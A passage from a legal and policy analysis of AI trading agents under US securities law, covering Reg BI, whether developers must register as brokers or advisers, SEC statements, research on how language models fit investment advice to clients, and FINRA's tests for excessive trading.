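A broker could still argue that a particular output was not a recommendation. An agent told to buy $100 of a named stock whenever it falls by 2% is carrying out the customer's plan, but if she asks it to grow her savings, it has to make the plan itself. Customers can switch between the two kinds of request within a single conversation, and the broker can't know in advance which they will make. A careful broker would have to build the agent for the stricter case or limit the requests it accepts.

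### Testing Robinhood's disclaimer

Robinhood said in its May launch announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders those agents place.

There is a good case that Reg BI does not cover these trades. The customer picks the agent and writes its instructions, another company trains the model, and Robinhood says nothing to the customer about whether to make any particular trade. Under the staff's reasoning about Firm B, those facts are enough to keep a trade outside the rule. Also, if brokers had to vouch for all software that sends them orders, most would probably allow only a few approved products, even though investors have long used newsletters, spreadsheets and their own programs without asking a broker's permission.

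According to SEC staff, retail customers cannot waive Reg BI's protections, so Robinhood's statement cannot release the company from the rule. The statement is useful only as a description of the facts, and a regulator could check whether it is accurate.

Some of the facts fit poorly with Robinhood's main argument, which is that these trades are self-directed. In the same announcement, Robinhood promises that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. That is a kind of monitoring, although it happens after the trade. Robinhood also tells customers that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing", because an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one.

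Robinhood's marketing could cause more trouble. In its announcement, Robinhood suggests that a long-term investor might have an agent check for concentration risk and rebalance the portfolio, and that someone who believes in semiconductors might have one build a portfolio around them. These suggestions are unlikely to count as recommendations because Robinhood addressed them to the public. If it sent the first one to a customer with most of her money in two stocks, along with a button to open an agentic account, that would look much more like a tailored call to open an account and follow a strategy, and the rule covers both. Nothing in the announcement indicates that Robinhood does this.

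Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write on LexBlog that the statutory definition of a broker raises a further difficulty when a firm gives software a way to place orders in the market. But Robinhood is already a registered broker, so the open question in its case is what it recommended.

Robinhood is probably right that Reg BI doesn't cover an outside agent's individual trades, because Robinhood didn't give the advice. That would be equally true without the disclaimer. The disclaimer gives less protection if Robinhood urges a particular customer to open the account. It doesn't cover the agent built into Robinhood's own app, since the wording concerns other companies' agents. Robinhood also still has the duties that don't depend on a recommendation, such as seeking the best reasonably available price for each order.

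### Whether the developer is a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as a person whose business is "effecting transactions in securities" for others. A "person" can be a human being, a company or a government body. An AI agent is none of these, so it can't be a broker, but its developer can. Debevoise writes that the developer or operator of an agentic tool that facilitates trades for others could count as a broker, depending on what the tool does. A broker generally has to register with the SEC before doing business.

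The statute does not define "effecting transactions," so courts consider whether the company solicits investors, earns money on each transaction, handles customers' assets, takes or routes orders, negotiates terms or gives advice. No single factor is decisive. Courts look at the whole arrangement and ask whether the company regularly takes part at the key points of a trade.

The SEC has long treated pay per transaction as a "hallmark" of a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). Like a commission, such pay creates a temptation to generate more transactions.

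A ruling in March 2024 showed that this kind of pay is not enough by itself to make a company a broker. The crypto company Coinbase offered wallet software that let people hold their own crypto assets and swap them on outside trading venues. It charged 1% of each swap until at least March 2023. The SEC sued, alleging among other things that Coinbase acted as an unregistered broker through the wallet because it advertised the software, compared prices across venues, sent users' orders to them and took a commission. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim but let most of the SEC's case go ahead.

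The judge reasoned that the wallet supplied the technical means for a trade but left every decision to the user, and that Coinbase had no control over the user's assets. In the judge's view, comparing prices was not advice, and linking a user to a trading venue was not what courts usually mean by routing an order. The judge contrasted Coinbase with a firm in an earlier case that had used its own discretion and given instructions on price and volume.

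That contrast is bad news for the developers of trading agents.

| What courts consider | Coinbase's wallet | Outside trading agent, approvals off |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the trade | The user | The agent, within the user's instructions |
| Advice on what to buy | None | Often |
| Part in the order | Connects the user to a venue | Sets the size and price and sends the order to a broker |
| Pay linked to the trade | 1% of each swap | Usually none; the user pays by subscription or token |
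| Custody of assets | None | None; the broker holds them |

Coinbase was paid like a broker but lacked a broker's discretion, whereas the developer of an outside agent usually has that discretion but isn't paid like a broker. If the developer also took a share of the broker's order-flow payments, it would have both, and would find it much harder to argue that it merely sells software. But the Coinbase ruling came from one trial judge, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it assessed only what the SEC had alleged.

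Per-action pay is harder to classify. Suppose a developer charges 10 cents for every action, and an agent looks up 60 prices and places three orders. The developer earns $6.30, but only 30 cents of that depends on the agent placing orders, so its stake in the trades is small. A court might see the fee as a charge for computing. It would probably take a different view if the developer charged $5 per order and nothing for look-ups.

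### The SEC staff's line for crypto software

On 13 April 2026, staff in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets made a distinction similar to the judge's. Their statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026), concerns software that helps people trade crypto assets that count as securities from wallets they control themselves. The user chooses the asset, the amount and the price, and the software turns those choices into commands a blockchain can read.

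The staff will not object if the provider operates without registering as a broker, even if it charges for each transaction. Fintech and Digital Assets counts 12 conditions. Several of them bear directly on agents:

- The fee must be fixed and must come from the user. It may be a flat amount or a percentage of each transaction, but it must be the same whatever the product, trading venue or counterparty.
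- The provider must not solicit specific trades or make recommendations.
- When it prepares a user's instructions, the software must rely on objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and that others can verify.
- Apart from the functions the staff describe, the software must not exercise discretion over trades or make decisions about them.

The provider also may not accept payment for order flow. The staff will consider the statement withdrawn after five years unless the SEC acts sooner.

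The statement doesn't help an agent that trades shares in a brokerage account, because it covers only crypto assets in users' own wallets. A learned agent that chose crypto trades would also fail the conditions, because its choices come from training and the developer cannot disclose in advance the parameters that produce them. The staff do not let the software tell users that one route offers the "best price". The law firm McDermott writes in *SEC broker-dealer registration for crypto interfaces* that the staff are concerned such a ranking can amount to discretion built into the software. Choosing which asset to buy involves far more discretion than ranking routes.

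Requiring a uniform fee removes a provider's reason to prefer one token or venue over another, but a provider that charges 1% on every swap still earns more when people trade more. That is tolerable with a wallet, because the user decides how often to trade. If an agent decides this instead, a uniform fee still prevents steering between products but doesn't discourage excessive trading.

Lawyers and brokers disagree about how far the statement departs from earlier practice. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) calls it the clearest acknowledgment so far that software for user-directed crypto trades is not by itself a broker. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, objects in *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* that the staff have made a major change to the historical reading of "broker", and asks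 the SEC to use formal rulemaking instead. SIFMA's members have a commercial interest, since they bear registration costs that the software companies would not. They still have a point, because a staff statement is not a rule and may be less durable.

### Whether the developer is an investment adviser

The law can also reach a developer through the Investment Advisers Act, which covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The compensation doesn't have to depend on trades, so a monthly subscription would count. This definition fits a company like OpenAI or Anthropic better than the definition of a broker does, and a company that meets it owes a fiduciary duty rather than the duties in Reg BI. Debevoise thinks an agentic tool that generates investment advice could trigger the Act's registration requirement.

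SEC staff have long said that a firm which regularly gives specific investment advice for pay can count as being in the business of giving it, even if that isn't the firm's main business. The developer of a general assistant could reasonably argue that it isn't in that business, because questions about shares are a small part of what its model does alongside tasks like writing code and planning holidays, but this argument might fail. It is weaker still for a company that builds and sells an agent specifically for trading.

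The developer might also claim the exclusion for publishers. The Act does not treat the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication of general and regular circulation as an adviser. In the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked the adviser registration of Christopher Lowe's company after he was convicted of offences involving investments, but he kept publishing newsletters for paying subscribers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exclusion protected him. This depended on his communications with subscribers staying "entirely impersonal", according to the passage of the opinion quoted in Cal Corporate Law's *Was This Whiz Kid an Investment Adviser?* (2016).

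An online service can let users customise what they see and still qualify. In August 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit against Seeking Alpha, a site that publishes investment research. In *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, the law firm Katten sees some reassurance in the decision for subscription services with customisable features, but warns operators of auto-trading platforms to remain careful.

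A developer could use that ruling to argue that its assistant is a very flexible publication, since it offers the same model to everyone, nobody on its staff reads the conversations, and the user supplies the personal details. But if a 67-year-old tells an assistant about her mortgage and her $200,000 in savings and asks what to buy, the answer she gets is written for her alone. That answer is hard to call entirely impersonal, especially if the agent can read her account. The Court in *Lowe* was thinking of relationships between people, so a judge would have to decide whether tailored advice from software counts as personal.

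### The precedent of auto-trading newsletters

Auto-trading is probably the closest precedent for a connected agent. The SEC's investor alert *All About Auto-Trading* (2009) describes how it works. A customer opens an account at a broker that has agreed to take instructions from an investment newsletter, and signs a form that lets the broker act on them. The broker then makes the newsletter's trades without consulting the customer about what to buy, how much or when. According to a 2005 SEC press release, the customer learns of each trade afterwards. Robinhood's arrangement for outside agents is very nearly the same, with an AI agent in place of the newsletter.

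The SEC says in its alert that it generally considers newsletter firms that engage in auto-trading to be investment advisers. The alert is guidance for the public and not a legal interpretation, but the SEC had already taken this position in a 2006 case against the newsletter publisher Weiss Research. Interactive Brokers contrasts that case with *Lowe* in its guidance on the publisher exclusion.

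State regulators have made the same argument in court. In Colorado, Marc Mandel ran a site that charged between 75 and 100 followers $1,000 to $2,000 a year to copy his trades through a platform called Ditto Trade. Followers could choose a "ditto all" setting, which copied every trade he made. A trial court found that Mandel had been giving investment advice without a licence, and ordered him and his company to pay $80,000 in restitution. On appeal, the state regulators' association argued in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae North American Securities Administrators Association, Inc* (2016) that "ditto all" gave Mandel discretion over his followers' accounts in practice, whatever the formal arrangement was. It conceded that no court had directly decided whether auto-trading alone makes someone an adviser.

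Agents differ from these newsletters in ways that help each side. Mandel chose the trades himself, and his followers could only copy him. Nobody at an AI company decides what a user's agent will buy, and the user gives the agent instructions and may write the whole strategy. But Mandel sent everyone the same trades, while an agent can fit its trades to one person's account, which makes it less like a publication than his newsletter was.

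Whether a developer counts as an adviser should therefore depend heavily on how much the user leaves to the agent. If the user writes a rule and the agent applies it, the developer resembles a software company. If the user names only a goal and the agent chooses the shares, the developer is doing work that the SEC has treated as advisory in the case of a newsletter. The same product can be used both ways on the same day, but registration applies to the whole company. A developer that wanted to stay clearly outside the Act could stop its model from picking securities, but many customers want a trading agent that picks them.

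### What the SEC has said

In a May 2026 speech on "AI & Agentic Finance", SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He placed AI in a line of tools that began with the telegraph. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not tell them which models to use. He was giving his own views, not the Commission's.

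For a broker's own agent, this principle leads to the same conclusion as FINRA's guidance. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) points out that the principle is less clear for an outside agent. The broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects them, so each can say that someone else deployed the tool. OpenAI deploys ChatGPT in the ordinary sense of the word, but Atkins was probably thinking of firms the SEC already regulates, and OpenAI's position under securities law is itself in dispute.

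Atkins also said the SEC should look further at how the definitions of broker and dealer apply to software that trades on blockchains, including issues from the April statement. That could lead to new exemptions. In September the SEC went further and let certain crypto projects support trading in tokenised stocks (shares represented on a blockchain) for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*. Neither step settles what duties a developer owes when its agent trades ordinary shares through an ordinary broker.

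House Democrats asked Atkins that question in a letter dated 23 June (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Seven members signed the published copy, and *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen. The members wrote that AI firms had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" even though their systems were making or enabling investment decisions for retail investors.

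Their 13 questions cover most of the gaps described above. They asked whether a customer's choosing an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, including those under Reg BI. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, an adviser or an associated person, and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether agents, or the companies that control them, will have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. The last question was whether the SEC's current powers are enough or Congress needs to legislate.

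The members asked for written answers by 31 July. On 13 August, elmerdata.ai could find no public reply, and none seems to have appeared since. The blog notes that this is not unusual. Members of the minority party can't compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late, in private or not at all.

The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. That advice is of some use to registered firms that know which duties they owe, but it doesn't help a developer work out whether it has to register.

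## Matching each recommendation to the client

Reg BI's care obligation requires a broker to check a recommendation against the product and then against the customer. It also covers whether a series of trades is excessive, but that concerns volume rather than fit. These requirements apply to a broker whose own AI agent gives the advice. They probably don't apply to the developer of an outside agent, but they offer a detailed standard for judging whether that agent's advice fits the client.

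### The product first, then the customer

A broker must understand an investment's risks, rewards and costs well enough to have a reasonable basis for believing that the investment could serve at least some retail customers. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations lists factors a broker should consider, including the investment's purpose, the costs of buying, holding and exiting it, how easily the customer could sell it, and how it would probably behave in different markets. A broker who recommends a fund that invests borrowed money without understanding how the borrowing magnifies losses does not meet this requirement, even if the fund suits the customer.

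The staff add that an individual adviser can't rely solely on a list of products the firm has approved, and must personally understand each one. This is hard to apply to a learned agent, because no person makes each recommendation and the agent can recommend a very wide range of products. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on thousands of invented investment scenarios, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named 2,961 different stocks. A broker that couldn't study that many would have to limit what its agent may recommend.

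The broker then needs a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given their investment profile. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that profile includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon they may want cash) and risk tolerance, plus anything else they disclose. Risk tolerance is how much risk a customer is willing to take. Income, savings, time horizon and liquidity needs determine their capacity for risk, meaning how much loss they could bear.

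A broker must always consider cost, though the cheapest product isn't automatically the right one. SEC staff also think a broker would find it hard to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation without considering the alternatives it could offer. They want the broker to start that comparison early and with a broad range of products, so comparing only the share classes of one fund would probably not be enough. If the broker can't get information it needs about the customer, it should generally wait until it can before making a recommendation.

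### One fund and two clients

A hypothetical fund holds shares in hundreds of companies, charges only 0.05% a year and is easy to sell, so a broker could reasonably believe that it suits some investors. Two clients each have $40,000 to invest.

| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 66 |
| Purpose of the money | Retirement in 30 years | Repaying a $40,000 loan in 18 months |
| Other savings | Six months' spending | Almost none |
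| Stated risk tolerance | Above average | Above average |
| Position if the fund falls 35% | $26,000, with decades to recover | $26,000, with $40,000 soon due |

Although both clients gave the same answer about risk, the fund is a sensible choice for Client A and a bad one for Client B, who would do better with a savings account or short-term government bonds.

Client A's broker must still consider alternatives. If the broker instead recommended a fund that held the same shares but charged 0.75%, and shares returned 6% a year before fees, the client would have about $41,000 less after 30 years, which is more than the original investment.

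### How much of the profile models use

A broker that looked only at stated risk tolerance would put both clients in the same fund. Ross and Lo (2026) found in *One Size Fits None* that language models tend to make this mistake, which the paper calls heuristic collapse. For the study, published in April, they generated 1,000 synthetic clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000. They varied the clients' traits almost independently to separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and three then-recent GPT-5.4 models, built a portfolio for each client from 20 products.

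Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's traits, and measured what share of the predictive weight each trait carried. These are the shares for risk tolerance:

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
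| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each trait's share, so a model that used only one trait would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, almost all of it from risk tolerance. Income contributed very little to most models' allocations.

It is right to rely partly on risk tolerance, since clients are entitled to decide how much risk they want, but Client B's problem comes from the traits that got little weight. The shares don't show how many individual portfolios were unsuitable. GPT-5.4 gave weight to a wider range of traits than GPT-4o, and for cash holdings it relied most on the client's liquid assets, which is sensible.

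Later models still respond strongly to the risk answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4 and Grok 4.7. The test used 800 real households from a US survey that asked the same people about risk in 2007 and 2009. Each model received a household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and one of the two risk answers, then recommended a percentage to hold in stocks. Only the risk answer differed between the two versions of each household's profile.

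In the wider survey, 41% of people had changed their answer. For those people, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Sending the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably become more cautious for good reason. But the swings were about as large in a second sample that answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

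Bakshi and colleagues estimate how far advice ought to move with a standard formula for noisy measurements:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, measured by how closely people's two answers agree, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should shift the adviser's estimate of the client's real attitude by a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This result depends on assumptions about how each model turns attitude into advice, and on ρ. If ρ were 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right and the others would have moved their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have.

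These models took age into account. For clients who gave the boldest answer, they recommended about 85% in stocks to those under 40 and 55% to those 60 and over. When clients gave the most cautious answer, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 test clients, whatever their age or wealth. This follows the clients' answers, but a 30-year-old who picked the lowest number in a bad week could miss decades of growth.

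Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's replies for life. Most would end up closer to textbook advice than they are now, holding diversified funds, more savings and fewer stocks as they aged. The results were similar with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model.

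The advice was weaker when it had to adapt to a change in someone's circumstances. It led to sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended more stocks to men than to women, and about a third of that gap remained when the requests were identical except for the gender label. So a model can improve on what most people do on their own and still fall short of a duty owed to an individual customer.

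### When the customer leaves things out

Customers often give little information when they ask for advice. A typical request, according to MIT Sloan, asks only where to invest $50 to start and $25 a month after that. A broker would need to ask about debts, savings and the purpose of the money before answering. *RealFin* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice finance questions and found that they often answer even when information is missing.

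*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) describes Indian mutual funds that come in two versions, with the same investments but different fees. An assistant that doesn't ask which version the customer holds can quote an accurate return that the customer won't receive.

Telling a model to behave like a professional adviser may not be enough to make it do so. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gave models roles with written duties, including financial adviser, and had simulated users put them under ordinary pressure. Failures clustered where the role required the model to withhold something the user wanted, such as a quick recommendation. The models tested (Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) are small or fairly old, and the method searches for failures, so the results don't show how common they are.

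If the customer doesn't mention risk, the model's recommendation may reflect its own default risk tolerance. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 complete an investor questionnaire 100 times each, without telling them what kind of person to answer as. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, with an average risk score of 24.7. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as moderate, at 20.0 and 19.7. All three changed their answers a great deal when told to respond as a risk-averse or risk-seeking person, so their defaults probably matter most when the customer has said little about risk.

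Models may also favour certain products. Zhi and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 repeatedly favoured Apple and Microsoft. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models from around 2025 equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US companies. Four of the six gave significantly more one-sided verdicts for some size groups than for others, and the group with the more one-sided verdicts was usually the biggest companies. Lee and colleagues read this as a preference for large companies, but their score is the same whether a model always buys or always sells, so it is weak evidence that models favour buying them.

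Shares in Apple or Microsoft, though not unsuitable in themselves, could be unsuitable for a customer who works at one of these companies or already owns a lot of both through a fund.

### The comparison with human advisers

Human advisers also match advice to clients imperfectly, and a broker could fairly object to a standard that its own staff don't meet. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 professionals at private banks in Western Europe. Advisers with a larger share of equities in their own portfolios tended to have clients with a larger share too, by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the adviser's share. Advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to pick the riskiest options for fictional clients, so clients choosing like-minded advisers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues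 (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, likewise found that professionals respond to the client's characteristics and to their own income and risk aversion.

The published version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study compares the same 190 advisers with nine language models, using ten fictional wealthy clients and seven possible portfolios. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. One configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices, but it may still have given individual clients different portfolios.

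An investment of £100,000 would grow to an estimated £230,700 in 20 years under the average human recommendation, compared with £189,100 under the most cautious AI configuration. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the £230,700 to about £190,300. The fee could therefore cancel most of the gain from the adviser's better judgement of risk.

No adviser achieves a perfect fit, so it would be unreasonable to demand one from an agent. A model's error can reach every customer who uses it, however, while human errors differ from one adviser to the next. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries and found that the advice depended much more on the model than on the country. A broker can also test a model far more thoroughly than an employee, by presenting the same client a thousand times with one fact changed. If an inexpensive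 test would have exposed a fault, the broker will struggle to show that it reasonably believed in the advice.

### What could give a broker a reasonable basis

The duty to have a "reasonable basis to believe" falls on the broker, so no one has to settle whether a model has beliefs. SEC staff treat the test as objective, judged on the facts at the time of the recommendation. The broker could try to base its belief on the agent's stated reasons, tests of the agent, or human review.

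Stated reasons are the easiest to collect, since the agent can write a paragraph for every trade and the broker can file it. But the paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation. In *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, the models' explanations referred to local circumstances while the advice stayed nearly the same, and the models failed to use the household's balance sheet even when they had it. Ross and Lo found something similar when they made GPT-5.4 search the web before advising. Its portfolios became more alike across clients, but two other models judged its explanations to be better, so a compliance officer who read only the explanations would have thought the advice had improved.

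Tests across many profiles can reveal this kind of fault, which Ross and Lo say spot checks of single portfolios can't. A firm might vary the client's answers and check that the advice moves in the right direction, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that this rewards the same sensitivity that turns a careless answer into a large change of portfolio. They recommend also giving the agent two answers from the same person.

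The rule applies to each customer, but even a good test measures only an agent's average performance. If 97% of an agent's test portfolios were suitable, the broker still wouldn't know whether the agent's portfolio for Client B was suitable. The results also go out of date when the developer changes the model.

Human review comes closest to the wording of the rule, because a person considers whether each recommendation suits the particular customer. Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour having AI write a first draft that a qualified professional can challenge or override. But review is slow and hard to combine with an agent that trades overnight without approval. Reviewers also see portfolios one at a time, and heuristic collapse is hardest to notice in a single plausible portfolio. Asking the customer to approve each trade is a poor substitute. The laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective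 Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) concluded that investors don't necessarily recognise good financial advice.

Fixed numerical limits could fill part of the gap, because software can check them before every order. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, set limits on volatility, fees and concentration for conservative, moderate and aggressive investors. They asked three models for portfolios, using prompts designed to steer them towards fashionable assets such as gold or technology shares. Depending on the model and prompting style, between 47.6% and 85.7% of first drafts broke at least one limit. A separate program then replaced each failing draft with the nearest portfolio that met all the limits, and every final portfolio passed.

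The failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the limits for conservative investors were so tight that every draft for them failed, and the models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) are smaller or older ones. The repair step is more useful because it doesn't depend on how well the model performs. But it guarantees compliance only with limits that someone has written down, and none of these limits would account for a loan due in 18 months.

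A broker would probably make its best case by combining tests before release, limits set for each customer and checked on every order, and a person to handle the cases those checks flag. Regulators may want more for a customer whose circumstances are unusual.

### Acting for months on one instruction

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that Reg BI doesn't require continuous monitoring. But an agent that picks trades for months on one instruction arguably makes a new recommendation each time, so the client's profile has to be good enough to support each one.

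SEC staff say a broker should generally update a customer's profile when it knows, or has reason to believe, that the profile has changed. Suppose a customer tells an agent in January to grow her savings. In March her salary stops arriving, and in April she withdraws $8,000. A human broker might not notice for months, but an agent with access to her account could detect each event the same day. A broker that let the agent keep buying volatile shares would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to ask whether her circumstances had changed.

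Before the first trade, the agent would have to ask what the money is for, when the customer needs it, what she earns and owes, what she holds elsewhere and how much she could lose without changing her plans. It should also ask more than one question about risk. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. But when they added three questions about particular investments, the advice became more cautious, and its consistency relative to the differences between people did not detectably improve. Those questions weren't designed to measure the same attitude, so a set that was might work better.

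If a client's new answer conflicts with an old one, the agent should ask which is right. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with scripted clients, who were clearer than real customers will be, and whose answer had moved by one level. When the client explained that the new answer was a mistake, one clarifying question cut the unwanted change in stocks from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still changed by the full amount.

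Simply warning the models that answers about risk are unreliable worked worse. Clients who had refused all risk then got 22% in stocks on average, instead of 4%.

A model doesn't retain information between runs by itself, so the surrounding software has to store the customer's profile and supply it each time. The record should include a date for each fact and whether the customer stated it or the agent inferred it. It should also include, for each trade, the profile and model version the agent used and the alternatives it considered. Otherwise the broker couldn't later show what basis it had for the trade at the time.

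The portfolio needs updating as well as the profile. If a customer starts with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks rise by half while bonds stay flat, she ends up with 69% in stocks without trading. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice let portfolios drift this way, and a more detailed prompt didn't fix it. The instruction would have to specify when to rebalance.

All this requires the agent to know a good deal about the customer's finances, which creates another risk. Many of the agents in Priyanshu and colleagues' trials chose costlier options for wealthier users. Hiding the financial details mostly prevented this, but a broker can't hide them because the agent needs them to judge how much loss the customer could bear. The broker would have to test separately whether the agent also uses them to pick costlier products.

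## Limiting how often an agent trades or acts

An agent can choose a suitable investment every time and still cost its user too much by trading too often, as some human brokers have done. If a customer keeps swapping one bank's shares for another's, each purchase may fit her profile, but after a year she owns much the same portfolio as before and has paid for every swap.

A series of recommended trades can breach Reg BI's care obligation even if each trade would pass alone. This duty is the part of broker law closest to the problem of per-action pay, because it limits trading volume without requiring anyone to find a bad trade.

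### How regulators measure excessive trading

To judge whether trading is excessive, regulators mostly rely on two ratios and one pattern of trading, all defined in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018). The turnover rate is a year's purchases divided by the average amount invested in the account. A customer with $10,000 invested who buys $60,000 of shares in a year has a turnover rate of 6, and has in effect replaced her whole portfolio six times. The cost-to-equity ratio is a year's trading costs divided by the account's average equity (the value of what it holds, minus any loans). It is the return the account must earn before the customer makes any money. The pattern is in-and-out trading, in which the customer sells some of a portfolio, puts the money into other securities, and soon sells those too.

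According to FINRA, a turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, and in-and-out trading over short periods can be enough by itself. A 20% ratio is high compared with the average return of the S&P index of US shares, which was 8% over 50 years, according to Kelly, a senior FINRA enforcement official, in *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*.

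FINRA cautions that no single test determines whether trading is excessive, because the right amount depends on the customer. Among the cases it cites, a turnover rate of 2.1 helped support a finding of excessive trading for customers with conservative aims, and in another, a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% was excessive. But in 1989 a disciplinary committee accepted a turnover rate of 9.6 for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford to lose. A broker that programmed its agent to stop just short of both markers would still let it trade too much for some customers and would restrict others unnecessarily.

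### Two brokers who traded too much

FINRA brought its first case under Reg BI against Charles Malico in October 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Issues First Reg BI-Related Fine* (2022) describes his customer as a 63-year-old tax preparer. The customer earned about $100,000 a year, had about $50,000 in liquid net worth, and held less than $30,000 on average in his account, according to Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* (2022). Malico recommended more than 350 trades in 17 months, or about one every trading day. FINRA suspended him for six months and fined him $5,000, and he neither admitted nor denied the findings.

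Jesse Krapf, who worked for the New York broker Spartan Capital, traded much less often. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024), in April 2020 he had an older business owner buy nearly $180,000 of shares in a biotechnology company and sell them two days later, which cost the customer $7,800 in commissions. The next day the customer bought nearly $82,000 of shares in a semiconductor company and sold them the same day at a loss, paying another $2,000. FINRA suspended Krapf for five months.

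| | Malico | Krapf |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2020 to November 2021 | October 2019 to April 2022 |
| Trades recommended | More than 350 | 58 |
| Trading costs | More than $54,000 | $96,496 |
| Average cost per trade | About $150 | About $1,660 |
| Cost-to-equity ratio | More than 158% | 104% |
| Customer's loss | More than $17,500 | $41,017 |

Krapf recommended fewer than two trades a month, but they were so large that the turnover rate was 23. A limit of ten orders a month would have stopped Malico but not Krapf, so capping the number of orders an agent can place would be a poor substitute for the ratios.

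In both cases the costs were larger than the loss, so the trades may well have made money before costs. Someone who tested only whether these brokers picked good shares might have found nothing wrong.

### Excessive trading without intent

In law, churning is a kind of fraud, though people often use the word for any excessive trading. A regulator can establish excessive trading without proving anyone's state of mind, but to establish churning it must prove scienter, which means that the broker intended to defraud the customer or at least recklessly disregarded the customer's interests.

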